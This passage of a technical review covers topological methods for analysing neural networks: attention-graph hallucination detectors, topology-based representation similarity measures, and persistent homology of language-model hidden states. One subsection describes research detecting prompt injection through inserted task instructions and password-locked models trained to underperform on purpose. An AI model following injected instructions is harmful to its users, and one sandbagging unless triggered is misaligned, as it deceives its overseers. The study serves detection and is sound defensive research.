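A detector can also learn directly from the attention graph. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHARM, a graph neural network in which each token repeatedly combines information from the tokens it attends to. CHARM keeps the direction of attention and each head's separate weights, which H0 discards, and can also use the model's activations. The table gives AUC. The final column shows the prompt-to-answer attention ratio for the first two data sets and graph eigenvalues for the others.

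| Data | CHARM, attention only | CHARM with activations | Best activation probe | Fixed attention measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (questions with documents) | 0.748 | 0.722 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| CNN (news summaries) | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.713 | 0.744 |
| Movies (factual recall) | 0.803 | 0.797 | 0.770 | 0.729 |
| Winobias (gender bias) | 0.704 | 0.778 | 0.766 | 0.741 |
| Math | 0.765 | 0.808 | 0.781 | 0.736 |

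Attention was most useful when the correct answer was in the prompt, which fits the idea behind TOHA. On Winobias and Math, a linear probe on activations beat the attention-only network, and combining the two gave the best results.

To see whether connections between tokens mattered, Frasca and colleagues removed the edges and retrained the network. AUC fell from 0.754 to 0.708 on CNN and from 0.817 to 0.806 on Math, where they used activations from a different layer. At least for summaries, then, the edges add useful information to the measurements of each token. This isn't evidence for barcodes in particular, since CHARM uses none and the study did not compare it with TOHA.

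CHARM had more difficulty with transfer between datasets. When trained on NQ and tested on CNN, it had an AUC of 0.641, below the simple attention ratio's 0.686. It did better than the ratio when trained on CNN and tested on NQ, with an AUC of 0.655 compared with 0.620.

### What a head computes

A feature can predict hallucinations or bad grammar without explaining what an attention head does. Suppose that in one head every token gives 0.8 of its attention to the previous token, and in another every token gives 0.8 to the first token. For five tokens, each head's attention graph has a spanning tree of four edges with weight 0.8, so both heads have the same H0 barcode, with four finite bars ending at 0.2. The template features used by Kushnareva's team would distinguish the two attention patterns.

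Bazarova and colleagues come closest to an explanation. Several of the heads that TOHA selects are among the model's 25 strongest copying heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and repeat what followed it. When such a head finds nothing to copy, it tends to attend to the first token, and this happened more often in hallucinated answers. Strong attention to the first token would by itself lower TOHA's score, so supported answers presumably have even stronger links to the words they copy.

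This account also suggests a way to choose heads without labels. Using only the four strongest copying heads, TOHA reached an AUC of 0.89 on CoQA with LLaMA-2-7B, almost the same as with labels. With Mistral-7B, it reached only 0.77, compared with 0.89 when labels were used. Switching these heads off would test more directly whether they help keep answers faithful to the prompt.

The patterns Jalilifard and colleagues found also vary by model. During hallucinations, attention was more spread out in LLaMA and Mistral, while tokens attended more to themselves in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B. The researchers warn that their features can't distinguish a failure to use the context from a lack of knowledge, or from the harmless tendency to attend to the first token or to punctuation.

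## Comparing two networks' representations by topology, 2021 onward

Two networks can represent the same images in different coordinates and with different numbers of neurons. A similarity measure has to separate these superficial differences from important ones. The standard measures compare dot products or find the rotation that best aligns the two representations. Since 2021, researchers have also compared representations by how their points connect. These topological measures can detect changes in clustering that the standard ones miss, but in an independent benchmark of 24 measures they performed worse overall than the standard ones.

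### CKA and Procrustes distance

The usual measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. After subtracting each neuron's average activation, let Kij be the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j in one representation, and Lij the same quantity in the other. Then

CKA = Σ Kij Lij / √(Σ Kij² · Σ Lij²),

where the sums run over all pairs. As *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) explains, CKA essentially measures the angle between the two tables of dot products. It equals 1 when the tables are proportional.

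The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best rotation. If A and B hold the centered activations, rescaled to the same overall size, its square is

min over R of ‖B − RA‖²,

where R can be any rotation or reflection.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found that CKA can miss large changes. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the measured distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between networks trained from different random seeds. CKA crossed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance crossed it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%.

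### Representation topology divergence

Barannikov, Trofimov and two co-authors introduced representation topology divergence (RTD) in 2021 and later helped turn it into a training loss. For connected pieces, it works as follows:

1. Compute the distances between all pairs of inputs in representations A and B, and divide each set of distances by its 0.9 quantile.
2. Build a combined graph C, where the distance between two inputs is the smaller of their distances in A and B.
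3. Raise the threshold. Start a bar when two groups of inputs merge in C, and end it when they merge in A.
4. Add up the lengths of the bars, which together form the cross-barcode.
5. Swap A and B, repeat, and average the two sums.

The full method computes its bars from a larger distance matrix that contains both A's distances and the combined ones, so it also captures loops that have formed in one graph but not yet in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) suggests averaging over ten random subsets of 500 inputs by default.

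*RTD-Lite* leaves out the loops, which reduces the calculation to two spanning trees:

RTD-Lite(A, B) = T(A) − T(C),

where T is the length of the minimum spanning tree.

Suppose A places four inputs at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, while B places them in two clusters, at 0, 1, 6 and 7. Without rescaling, every distance in A is at most as large as in B, so C is the same as A. The tree has length 3 for C and 7 for B. Comparing B with C gives one bar, from 1 to 5, for a total of 4. Comparing A with C gives no bars, for a total of 0, so the average of the two directions is 2.

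Rescaling changes this result. The 0.9 quantile of the pairwise distances is 2.5 for A and 6.5 for B. Dividing each network's distances by its quantile leaves the two clusters in B tighter than the same pairs in A. The sum starting from A, which was zero before rescaling, is now 0.49, larger than the sum of 0.37 starting from B.

For the same four inputs, CKA is 0.91 and the squared Procrustes distance is 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 2. Both values indicate that the representations are nearly the same, because the inputs keep their order and rough positions. RTD detects the gap between the clusters, but so would a list of the gaps between neighbors, which are 1, 1 and 1 in A and 1, 5 and 1 in B.

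### Tests on clusters and layers

The standard artificial test starts with 300 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud and splits them into 2 to 12 clusters around a circle. Tulchinskii and colleagues, who developed RTD-Lite, compared the original cloud with each split version. RTD changed steadily with the number of clusters, while CKA changed erratically. RTD-Lite also changed steadily, but fell as the number of clusters rose.

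*Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, by Wang and Hu, calls this falling trend anomalous. Tulchinskii and colleagues had explained it by noting that many clusters around a circle start to resemble a single group again. Both views are defensible, so the test can't settle which measure is better. In a clearer test, with one to five rings, RTD and RTD-Lite tracked the difference in the number of rings, but CKA did not.

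Tulchinskii and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and tried to match each layer with its counterpart in another network. Matching with RTD or RTD-Lite was correct 98% of the time, only slightly more often than matching with CKA (96%).

RTD-Lite was also faster, taking 3.75 minutes on 50,000 images, while CKA took 36 and full RTD ran out of memory. The CKA time grows with the cube of the number of inputs, but linear CKA can avoid this. The numerator of linear CKA equals the sum of squared entries in a table with one row per neuron in A and one column per neuron in B, so it takes much less computation when the layers have far fewer neurons than inputs.

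Wang and Hu proposed a symmetric version, SRTD, which doesn't need to be computed in two directions. It compares the combined graph with another graph built from the larger of each pair of distances. The version without loops is the difference in length between the two graphs' spanning trees, which is 7 − 3 = 4 in the unscaled example.

SRTD fixes the asymmetry but not the problem of comparing scores across layers. In an eight-layer network, measures in the RTD family sometimes put the first layer closer to the last than a middle layer was. Wang and Hu blame the rescaling by a quantile, and therefore introduced normalized topological similarity (NTS), which uses ranks:

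1. Find the minimum spanning tree of each representation.
2. Collect every pair of inputs joined by an edge in either tree.
3. Compute the rank correlation between these pairs' distances in A and in B.

A second version replaces each distance with the threshold at which the two inputs become connected. Both versions showed similarity falling smoothly with the distance between layers, as CKA did. Unlike CKA, they also showed a sharp change at the final pooling layer, which averages over image positions. The experiment did not test whether this change affected what information a classifier could extract from the layer.

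### Barcode distances between layers

One can also compute a barcode for each layer and compare the barcodes, without matching the inputs. In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) did this for 100 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 images, they kept the activation vector at the position where it was longest. They compared the barcodes using a sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages over one-dimensional projections of the persistence diagrams.

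The distances between layers within one network closely matched those between two networks with different seeds, with an average correlation of 0.91. But the measure failed the deletion test of Ding and colleagues, and its sensitivity depended heavily on the layer. Differences in scale and dimension between layers also affect bar lengths, so average nearest-neighbor distances would be a useful baseline here too.

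Purvine and colleagues also drew Mapper graphs from the activations for 50,000 images, using vector length as the lens. In the last convolutional layer, nodes containing several classes branched into nodes with one class each. When they sampled activations mainly from the foreground of each image, the branches were visible one layer earlier. The pattern remained when they added a little noise to the images, and similar branches appeared in four networks trained on ImageNet.

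They measured the separation by node purity, which is one divided by the number of classes in a node. Purity generally rose with depth. This measure ignores the proportion of each class, so a node with 99 cats and one dog has a purity of 0.5. Larger nodes also tend to contain more classes, and the clustering distance that determines node size differed between layers. Linear probes would again be the natural baseline.

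### Similarity from the weights alone

In *Characterizing and Measuring the Similarity of Neural Networks with Persistent Homology*, Pérez-Fernández, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021) compared networks by their weights rather than their activations. The goal was to recognize networks trained for the same task, whatever their architecture. They turned each fully connected network into a directed graph, reversed the edges with negative weights, and used the size of the weights as the threshold. They then computed homology up to H3 and compared summaries of the barcodes.

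The experiments used five data sets of images and text, and varied the layer width, number of layers, number of classes and order of the input features, with five training runs per configuration. In the topological comparison, networks that differed only in input order and random seed were close together, and the networks for each data set formed their own group. The size of the difference between weight matrices did not reveal this similarity.

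The baseline was bound to fail because it compares weights position by position, and two networks can have the same neurons in a different order. A histogram of the weights would be a fairer baseline. The input-order control is also easier to pass than it looks. In a fully connected network with random starting weights, reordering the inputs only relabels the first layer's neurons, so the control mainly measures variation between training runs.

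The grouping by data set could come partly from size, since the data sets have different numbers of inputs and classes. Topological distance also grew with layer width and depth, which conflicts with the goal of ignoring architecture. For the CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST networks, the method left out the convolutional weights, where most of the feature extraction happens. It also ignores activation functions, so two networks that compute different functions can have the same barcode.

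### What each measure ignores

The table shows how the activation-based measures respond to a change in only one of the two representations. Distances are Euclidean, and Procrustes distance and RTD use their usual rescaling.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Shuffling which input has which activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | No change | No change | Changes |
| Procrustes distance | No change | No change | Changes |
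| RTD | No change | No change | Changes |
| NTS | No change | No change | Changes |
| Distance between barcodes | No change | Changes | No change |

The last column matters most for comparing function. Suppose one network groups images by object and another by background color, and both form ten equally spaced clusters of the same size and shape. Their barcodes can be identical even though the two representations suit different classification tasks. CKA, Procrustes distance, RTD and NTS can detect the difference because they match points that come from the same input.

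Invariance to rotation and scaling is usually harmless, since the next layer's weights can undo both. It is less clear whether a measure should also be invariant to uneven stretching. A linear classifier can undo an invertible stretch, but the stretch changes distances and so can change every measure in the table, which means that none of them measures exactly what a later layer can use.

### Do topological differences predict different behavior?

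In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven data sets of graphs, text and images. One test used ten networks that differed only in their training seed and checked whether pairs with less similar representations also gave less similar outputs. Another checked whether a measure could group networks by how much their training data had been altered, for example by distorting images. A third checked whether similarity fell with the distance between layers.

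The table gives the published example from each domain. The scores are rank correlations for output differences and layer order, and areas under the precision-recall curve for altered training data. Higher scores are better. GraphSAGE is a graph neural network.

| Test | Network | RTD | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output differences | GraphSAGE | −0.14 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Output differences | BERT | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
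| Output differences | ResNet18 | −0.18 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Altered training data | GraphSAGE | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Altered training data | BERT | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Altered training data | ResNet18 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Layer order | GraphSAGE | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Layer order | BERT | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Layer order | ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

RTD was the best of the three at ordering ResNet18's layers and at recognizing altered training data for GraphSAGE. But it was the worst at predicting output differences for all three networks, and for two of them the correlation was slightly negative. This counts against RTD as a measure of function, although networks that differ only by seed may behave too similarly to give a strong signal, and ten networks give only 45 pairs to compare.

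Klabunde and colleagues found that no measure did best in every domain. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Topological measures generally did less well than measures based on alignment, pairwise similarities or nearest neighbors. Jaccard similarity did best for vision. It computes how much each input's set of nearest neighbors overlaps between the two representations, so a measure can capture informative local structure without computing a barcode.

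Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, combine topology with ordinary distances in a family of statistics that keeps topological information while giving less weight to exact geometry. They test these statistics on brain scans and on simulated data, where the right answer is clear because the network layer that generated the data is known.

### Tracing families of language models

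In 2026, Wang and Hu applied NTS to language models, using the last token's activations for 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. They compared the layers within each model and found that models from the same family had similar patterns, for the Qwen, InternLM, Baichuan and Llama families. CKA gave consistent patterns only for InternLM.

They then compared 17 models pairwise at the sixth layer. CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs outside the Llama family, which made different families hard to distinguish. NTS scores were more spread out. NTS also gave a high similarity between a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the Qwen2.5 family, while CKA gave a surprisingly low one. A measure that detects such relationships could help trace where a model came from.

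The evidence is mainly heatmaps, without an error rate for identifying related models. Wang and Hu chose the sixth layer because it separated the models best. They also standardized the activations before computing NTS but do not describe doing so for CKA, which a few high-variance directions can dominate.

The wider spread of scores may come partly from how NTS selects pairs. With 1,000 inputs, the two spanning trees contain at most 1,998 of the 499,500 possible pairs. If two representations are unrelated, pairs from the first tree are close together in the first representation but usually far apart in the second, and pairs from the second tree are close together in the second but usually far apart in the first. The rank correlation is then negative instead of zero. Representational similarity analysis, an older method, can compute the same rank correlation over all pairs. Running it on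 the same standardized activations would show whether the spanning trees help identify related models.

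## Persistent homology of language model hidden states and embeddings, 2022 onward

Wang and Hu compared whole models by their activations at the last token of each text. Barcodes of such activations can also describe how a single model represents its vocabulary, one prompt or a collection of prompts. Researchers have found that barcodes differ greatly between ordinary and manipulated prompts, and less between clear and ambiguous questions. However, most of the evidence comes from H0, which measures how far apart neighboring points are. Differences in scale, effective dimension or prompt length could produce some of the same results.

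### Vocabularies, single prompts and collections of prompts

A language model first looks up a fixed vector for each token, called the token's embedding. The model's layers then turn each embedding into a series of hidden states, which depend on the surrounding text. Researchers build three kinds of point cloud from these vectors.

| Cloud | What each point represents | What the barcode describes |
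|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The embedding of one token | How the model arranges its vocabulary |
| One prompt | The hidden state of one token in the prompt, at a chosen layer | How the model represents that text |
| Many prompts | The hidden state of one prompt's final token, at a chosen layer | How a collection of prompts is arranged |

A vocabulary cloud is the same for every prompt, so it can't show how the model responds to a text. A one-prompt cloud gives each prompt its own barcode, which a classifier can use, but the number of points in the cloud depends on the prompt's length.

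Studies of many prompts use the final token's hidden state because only that state can depend on the whole prompt. The resulting barcode depends on the prompts chosen as well as the model. For example, adding 100 near-copies of one prompt would add about 100 very short H0 bars without changing how the model processes any prompt.

### Early studies of fine-tuned models

In *BERTops*, Chauhan and Kaul (2022) used barcodes to predict BERT's test accuracy after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). For each class in ten text-classification data sets, they computed H0 and H1 from BERT's final layer and combined the bars into a score that is low when the class is compact. Across the data sets, the score had a rank correlation of −0.515 with accuracy, compared with −0.442 for two standard measures of cluster quality. With only ten data sets, neither correlation is statistically significant,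 and the gap between them is small.

Other researchers visualized the point clouds with Mapper. *TopoBERT*, by Rathore, Zhou and colleagues (2023), is an interactive tool that shows how fine-tuning rearranges word representations. Its lens is the length of each vector, and it covers the range of lengths with 50 intervals that overlap by 50%. It measures the mix of labels in a node by entropy, which accounts for how common each label is. *TopoAlign* (2026) uses the same lens and intervals to compare layers and training stages of two BERT models.

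*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) reports that fine-tuning makes the connected components of a Mapper graph more uniform in label, especially for sentences on which human annotators agree. A linear probe would probably also detect this separation, since the model was fine-tuned on those labels. The graph also shows how one class can occupy several separate regions.

*Hidden Holes* (2024) examines an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads text one step at a time. As its predictions improved during training, its hidden states gained holes and its input embeddings lost them. The paper suggests using this trend to decide when to stop training. But as with neural persistence, the trend alone doesn't show that the holes matter.

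### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up and has the same dimension everywhere, like the surface of a ball. Many analyses of language models assume that their embeddings lie near one. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this by counting the tokens within a distance r of each token. On a D-dimensional manifold with even density, this count N(r) grows like r^D, so

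log N(r) ≈ D log r + constant.

A plot of log N(r) against log r should therefore be a straight line with slope D. For the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope was about 53, so increasing the radius by 1% takes in about 69% more tokens.

A significant change in slope counts against a low-curvature manifold. Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser hypothesis, a fiber bundle, in which each point of a simple base space can have extra dimensions attached. Under this hypothesis, the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise.

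Tests of the manifold hypothesis rejected it at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 54 of Pythia-6.9B's 50,254, 33 of Llemma-7B's 32,016 and 40 of Mistral-7B's 32,016. One irregular token is enough to show that the vocabulary isn't a smooth manifold with low curvature. But these tokens make up about 0.1% of each vocabulary, and the test is inconclusive for the rest. The fiber-bundle tests produced 19 rejections for GPT-2, three for Mistral, one for Llemma and none for Pythia.

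Uneven density could also cause rejections. Suppose the points lie on a flat plane with one small, dense patch. If we count points outward from the middle of the patch, the slope starts at 2, drops at the edge of the patch, and later rises toward 2 again. The test could then reject both hypotheses even though the plane is smooth.

Robinson and colleagues note that some of the irregular tokens, such as "monitor", have several meanings. Many ordinary tokens do too, so a comparison with the rest of the vocabulary is needed to tell whether multiple meanings explain the irregularity. Robinson and colleagues also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will get less stable responses, but leave testing this to future work. Their method counts neighbors and doesn't compute barcodes.

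### Tracking loops across layers

Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, followed loops among prompts from layer to layer. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, each with 32 layers, using clouds of 500 prompts. At each layer, they linked every prompt to its four nearest neighbors and filled in groups of up to five prompts that were all linked to one another. HalluZig's zigzag passes from layer to layer through the union of two graphs, but theirs passes through the intersection of the complexes K1 and K2:

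K1 ⊇ K1 ∩ K2 ⊆ K2.

Early layers produced many short-lived loops, while loops that formed in the middle layers tended to last longest. The next layers brought few changes, and then many new loops formed in the last two or three layers. The effects of removing layers roughly matched this pattern. Removing five adjacent layers near the start reduced accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, almost to chance. Removing layers after the middle did much less damage until close to the end.

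A zigzag persistence method uses the persistence of short-lived loops to choose which layers to remove from a language model. It was compared with two methods based on the similarity between layers, which always chose the same layers as each other. Over 11 combinations of model and benchmark, pruning with the zigzag method gave higher accuracy in five, lower accuracy in three and the same accuracy in three. The largest difference was for Mistral on MMLU, where accuracy was 53.2% with the zigzag method and 38.2% with the similarity methods, compared with 62.4% for the full model.

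Many of these loops may reflect only the number of links. A connected graph of 500 prompts with 2,000 links has 1,501 independent cycles before any triangles are filled, and Gardinazzi and colleagues chose four neighbors per prompt because that setting gave the most holes. How long a loop lasts then depends largely on how many layers its linked prompts remain neighbors. A natural baseline is the share of each prompt's nearest neighbors that stays the same from one layer to the next.

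### Noise in thousands of dimensions

Hidden states often have thousands of coordinates, and a little noise in each can hide a loop. Suppose points lie on a circle of radius 1 in a space with D = 4,096 dimensions, and every coordinate gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1. The expected squared distance between two points is

(distance without noise)² + 2Dσ².

The first term is at most 4, but the second is about 82. Adjacent points on the circle are now about 9.05 apart and opposite points about 9.27. Without noise, a densely sampled circle has an H1 bar from nearly 0 to 1.73. With noise, even if every distance took its expected value, the bar would run only from about 9.05 to 9.22. Each distance also varies randomly by about 0.10, so links across the circle can appear before links along it, and the loop's bar can be hard to tell from the other short bars.

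PCA would find this circle easily given enough points, because the variance along each of the circle's two directions is about 50 times that of the noise. A barcode computed after PCA could recover the loop, but a plot of the first two components would show it too.

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) used as a control 160 points drawn from a Gaussian cloud with as many dimensions as the hidden states and equal variance in every direction. The cloud has no holes, but the sample produced about 238 H1 bars. Its H0 entropy was about 5.07, the maximum for 159 bars (ln 159), so the bars must have had nearly equal lengths. The hidden states of fine-tuned models had similar H0 entropies.

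Barcodes can also differ for reasons that have little to do with holes.

| Difference between clouds | Likely effect on the barcode | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Larger scale | Every bar is longer, but the number of bars stays the same | Divide all distances by their average |
| More variation in vector length | Isolated points produce long H0 bars | Rescale every vector to length one |
| More effective dimensions | Neighbors are farther apart relative to the whole cloud, and there are usually more loops | Compare with Gaussian points that have the same mean and covariance |
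| More tokens in a prompt | More H0 bars, and usually more loops | Match prompts by length, and test length as a predictor |

### Barcodes of manipulated prompts

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, compared hidden states under normal conditions and under two kinds of attack. In the first, a document supplied with the user's request contains instructions for a different task. In the second, someone trains the model to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. The team tested the first on Phi-3-mini, Phi-3-medium, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B and two sizes of Llama 3, and the second on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

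For each layer and condition, Fay and colleagues drew 64 clouds of 4,096 final-token states and summarized every barcode with 41 statistics. In all six models, states from prompts with inserted instructions had later H0 deaths, which means they were farther from their neighbors. These states usually had fewer loops, which formed later and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression", although the points are more spread out. The change in the number of loops was less consistent than the change in H0 deaths. In Llama 3 70B, for example, the number of loops rose in some layers and fell in others.

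A logistic regression on these topological statistics separated the two conditions perfectly at every layer. For Mistral, a linear classifier trained on raw activations was 99.5% accurate at layer 1 and 100% accurate at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32. The linear classifier's task was harder because it classified single prompts, while the logistic regression classified clouds of 4,096 prompts.

Averaging over that many prompts makes tiny differences easy to detect. If a measurement differs by 0.1 standard deviations between two conditions, it would classify about 52% of single prompts correctly. The average over 4,096 independent prompts has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so it would classify more than 99.9% of clouds correctly.

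The clouds also overlap, and test clouds share prompts with training clouds. The collection has just over 62,000 examples, so 128 clouds of 4,096 use each one about eight times on average. A matched baseline would use the same clouds and splits but replace the barcode with the average activation or the average distance to the nearest neighbor.

Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes separate the conditions well, but argue that barcodes explain how the conditions differ. The average H0 death was the most important statistic at every layer, so the distance between neighboring points accounts for much of this explanation. Enlarging the point cloud uniformly could delay the H0 deaths, but it can't reduce the number of loops. Enlarging it while reducing its effective dimension could do both. Comparing the barcodes with those of Gaussian clouds with the same covariances would test this.

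The team also applied PCA to small neighborhoods of states, without using topology. In the middle layers, variance was spread over more directions when the model followed or ignored the attack instructions inserted in a prompt than it was for clean prompts. When the model refused them, the variance was more concentrated.

An inserted task also adds text and may change the topic, so a good control would insert harmless instructions of the same length. The pattern did persist for attacks designed to evade an activation-based detector.

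A second analysis computes a barcode for each prompt by treating neurons as points whose coordinates are their activations in two consecutive layers. Neurons whose activations barely change lie near the diagonal, and those whose activations change a lot can form loops away from it. In Mistral, total H1 persistence started higher for clean prompts and fell in deeper layers, while for manipulated prompts it started lower and rose. The two groups diverged around layer 12.

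This difference survived when the team standardized each layer's activations, so a simple change in scale doesn't explain it. It disappeared when they shuffled the neurons, which shows that it depends on how individual neurons change between layers. The ordinary correlation between the two layers' activations depends on this too, and would be a much simpler baseline.

### Barcodes during fine-tuning

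Malhotra and colleagues used the same 41 statistics to follow four models through fine-tuning on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture. They started with three models that had only been pretrained (TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B and Mistral-7B) and one that could already follow instructions (Phi-3-mini). At each checkpoint, they recorded the final token's hidden states at five layers for 250 prompts per condition and drew 64 overlapping subsamples of 160 points.

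Each prompt appears about 41 times across these subsamples. Malhotra and colleagues show that treating the subsamples as independent greatly exaggerates statistical significance, so they average them before comparing models.

The team measured the speed of change as the Wasserstein distance between the H1 barcodes of consecutive checkpoints. With checkpoints every five steps, the fastest change came 5 to 20 steps into training for Gemma, Phi-3-mini and Mistral. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, the change was significantly more concentrated in the first third of the period than when the team shuffled the checkpoints.

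Three simpler measures also showed the early burst: the movement of the cloud's center, its total variance and the average distance between points. In Gemma, the first two had returned to baseline by about step 35, while the barcode distance stayed higher. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that persistent homology captures continuing changes that the other measures miss.

However, the simple measures are averages over the whole point cloud, so opposite changes can cancel. A Wasserstein distance adds up the sizes of the changes in many short bars, so small random movements can keep it high. A fairer baseline would average the absolute changes in pairwise distances.

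The evidence that different training data produce different barcodes is weaker. In Gemma, a few H1 statistics differed by about one to two standard deviations (Hedges' g) between the two most distinct kinds of training. But each kind had only one full run per model, so variation between runs could explain the differences. The team repeated the early steps with three random seeds in three models and found no separation by training data, with p-values of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.998. Values this close to 1 mean that runs on different data were more alike than in most random groupings, which could happen if the seed mattered more than the data.

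The barcodes of the three pretrained models changed even though their refusal rates on harmful prompts stayed around 2–3%. In Phi-3-mini, refusal rates rose to between 8% and 40%. The pretrained models' next-token probabilities, a finer measure of behavior, did change. The change in barcodes peaked five steps before the change in these probabilities in five of nine comparisons, and at the same checkpoint in the other four. The checkpoints were five steps apart, so this is weak evidence that the topology changes first.

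### Detecting and steering ambiguous questions

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, wanted to recognize ill-posed questions, such as those with an ambiguous word or a missing date, and make the model ask for clarification. They computed a barcode for each question from the PCA-reduced hidden states of its tokens at one layer. They summarized each barcode with three H0 statistics (the average bar length, the entropy, and the share of the total length in the five longest bars) and four H1 statistics.

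AmbigQA pairs each ambiguous question with a clear version. CLAMBER has one well-posed class and eight kinds of ill-posed question. The table gives macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged equally over all classes) in percent, averaged over eight Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

| Predictor | AmbigQA | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|
| H0 and H1 statistics | 78.6 | 39.4 |
| H0 statistics only | 78.6 | 36.5 |
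| H1 statistics only | 66.7 | 25.3 |
| Seven selected neurons | 75.5 | 36.6 |
| Best prompting method | 54.1 | 35.8 |

Loop features (H1) added nothing on AmbigQA. On CLAMBER, they raised the score for all eight models, by 1.0 to 4.5 points, which is better evidence that H1 carries additional information. The comparison with seven neurons gives both classifiers the same number of inputs, but it discards thousands of other activations. Jiang and colleagues don't report a linear probe on the full hidden state or a classifier based on prompt length.

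Prompt length could explain much of the AmbigQA result. Clarifying a question often means adding a date, a place or another detail, which makes it longer. If all H0 bars had the same length, the five longest would make up 56% of the total bar length for a 10-token question but 26% for a 20-token question. A classifier could therefore learn prompt length from these H0 features, as it could from those used for grammar.

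The results are consistent with this explanation. On AmbigQA, the topological scores ranged only from 78.0 to 79.3 across the eight models, as expected if the signal came mainly from the wording. The scores from selected neurons ranged from 66.5 to 83.6. On CLAMBER, the topological classifier recognized essentially every question in the class that contains misleading examples, which presumably make the prompts longer.

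Jiang and colleagues also prove that the barcodes can separate clear from ambiguous questions if the hidden states of ambiguous ones form sufficiently distinct groups or loops. The conditions are demanding. If questions have at most 20 tokens and ambiguous ones form at least two groups, the H0 part of the theorem requires the gap between groups to be more than 19 times the distance at which a clear question's tokens connect. The theorem doesn't show that real questions have this geometry.

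To steer a model, the method finds training questions with similar topological statistics. The model had asked for clarification or declined to answer on some of these questions, and had answered the others directly. The method subtracts the average activation for the directly answered questions from the average for the rest, then adds a multiple of the difference to the model's hidden states. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4.1 judged acceptable, on questions that the unsteered models had handled badly.

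| Model and data | Topological neighbors | Seven-neuron steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AmbigQA | 76.2 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CLAMBER | 57.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, AmbigQA | 35.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, CLAMBER | 36.4 | 23.5 |

The gains are large, but results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 20.8 points for Qwen on AmbigQA. The test also doesn't measure how often steering makes a model ask for clarification of clear questions.

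The two methods differ in more than their use of topology. The baseline changes only seven neurons and uses the same direction for every question, while the topological method can change all neurons and computes a new direction for each one. Choosing the same number of examples at random, or by the similarity of their average activations, would test whether the barcodes help.

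## What topology finds beyond linear probes and sparse autoencoders, 2024 onward

Nobody knows the true shape of most clouds of hidden states, which makes it hard to judge what a barcode has added. Weekdays are a convenient exception. Several language models arrange them in a circle, and researchers have studied that circle with linear probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and direct interventions. Topology could go beyond those methods in three ways:

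- Prediction: topological features predict something better than matched linear or sparse baselines.
- Discovery: topology reveals a structure that the other methods missed.
- Causation: altering the topological structure changes what the model does.

The evidence on whether topology helps prediction is mostly unfavorable. In November 2026, plain attention statistics scored higher than H0 (connected components) at judging grammar, and weight variance accounts for nearly all of neural persistence in deep networks. Jiang and colleagues got a small gain from loops on one data set, but they did not test a probe on the full hidden state.

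The best evidence on discovery and causation concerns feature manifolds, which are curved sets along which a model represents a quantity such as a date or a count. Researchers found the best-known ones with sparse autoencoders and PCA. Experiments that alter these manifolds show that their curvature matters, but provide much less evidence about their loops.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Two days that are k steps apart lie at distance 2 sin(πk/7), so the only distances are 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95. At a threshold of 0.87, each day connects to its two neighbors, which ends six H0 bars and begins a loop. At 1.56, days two steps apart connect, and the new triangles form a band around the hole without filling it. At 1.95, every pair connects and the hole fills. H1 therefore has one bar, from 0.87 to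 1.95.

Two PCA coordinates capture all the variance in these points, and a labeled plot of them also shows where each day falls on the circle, which the barcode does not. If the days were in a random order around the circle, the barcode would be identical, but the scrambled order would be obvious in the plot.

### Finding circles with a sparse autoencoder

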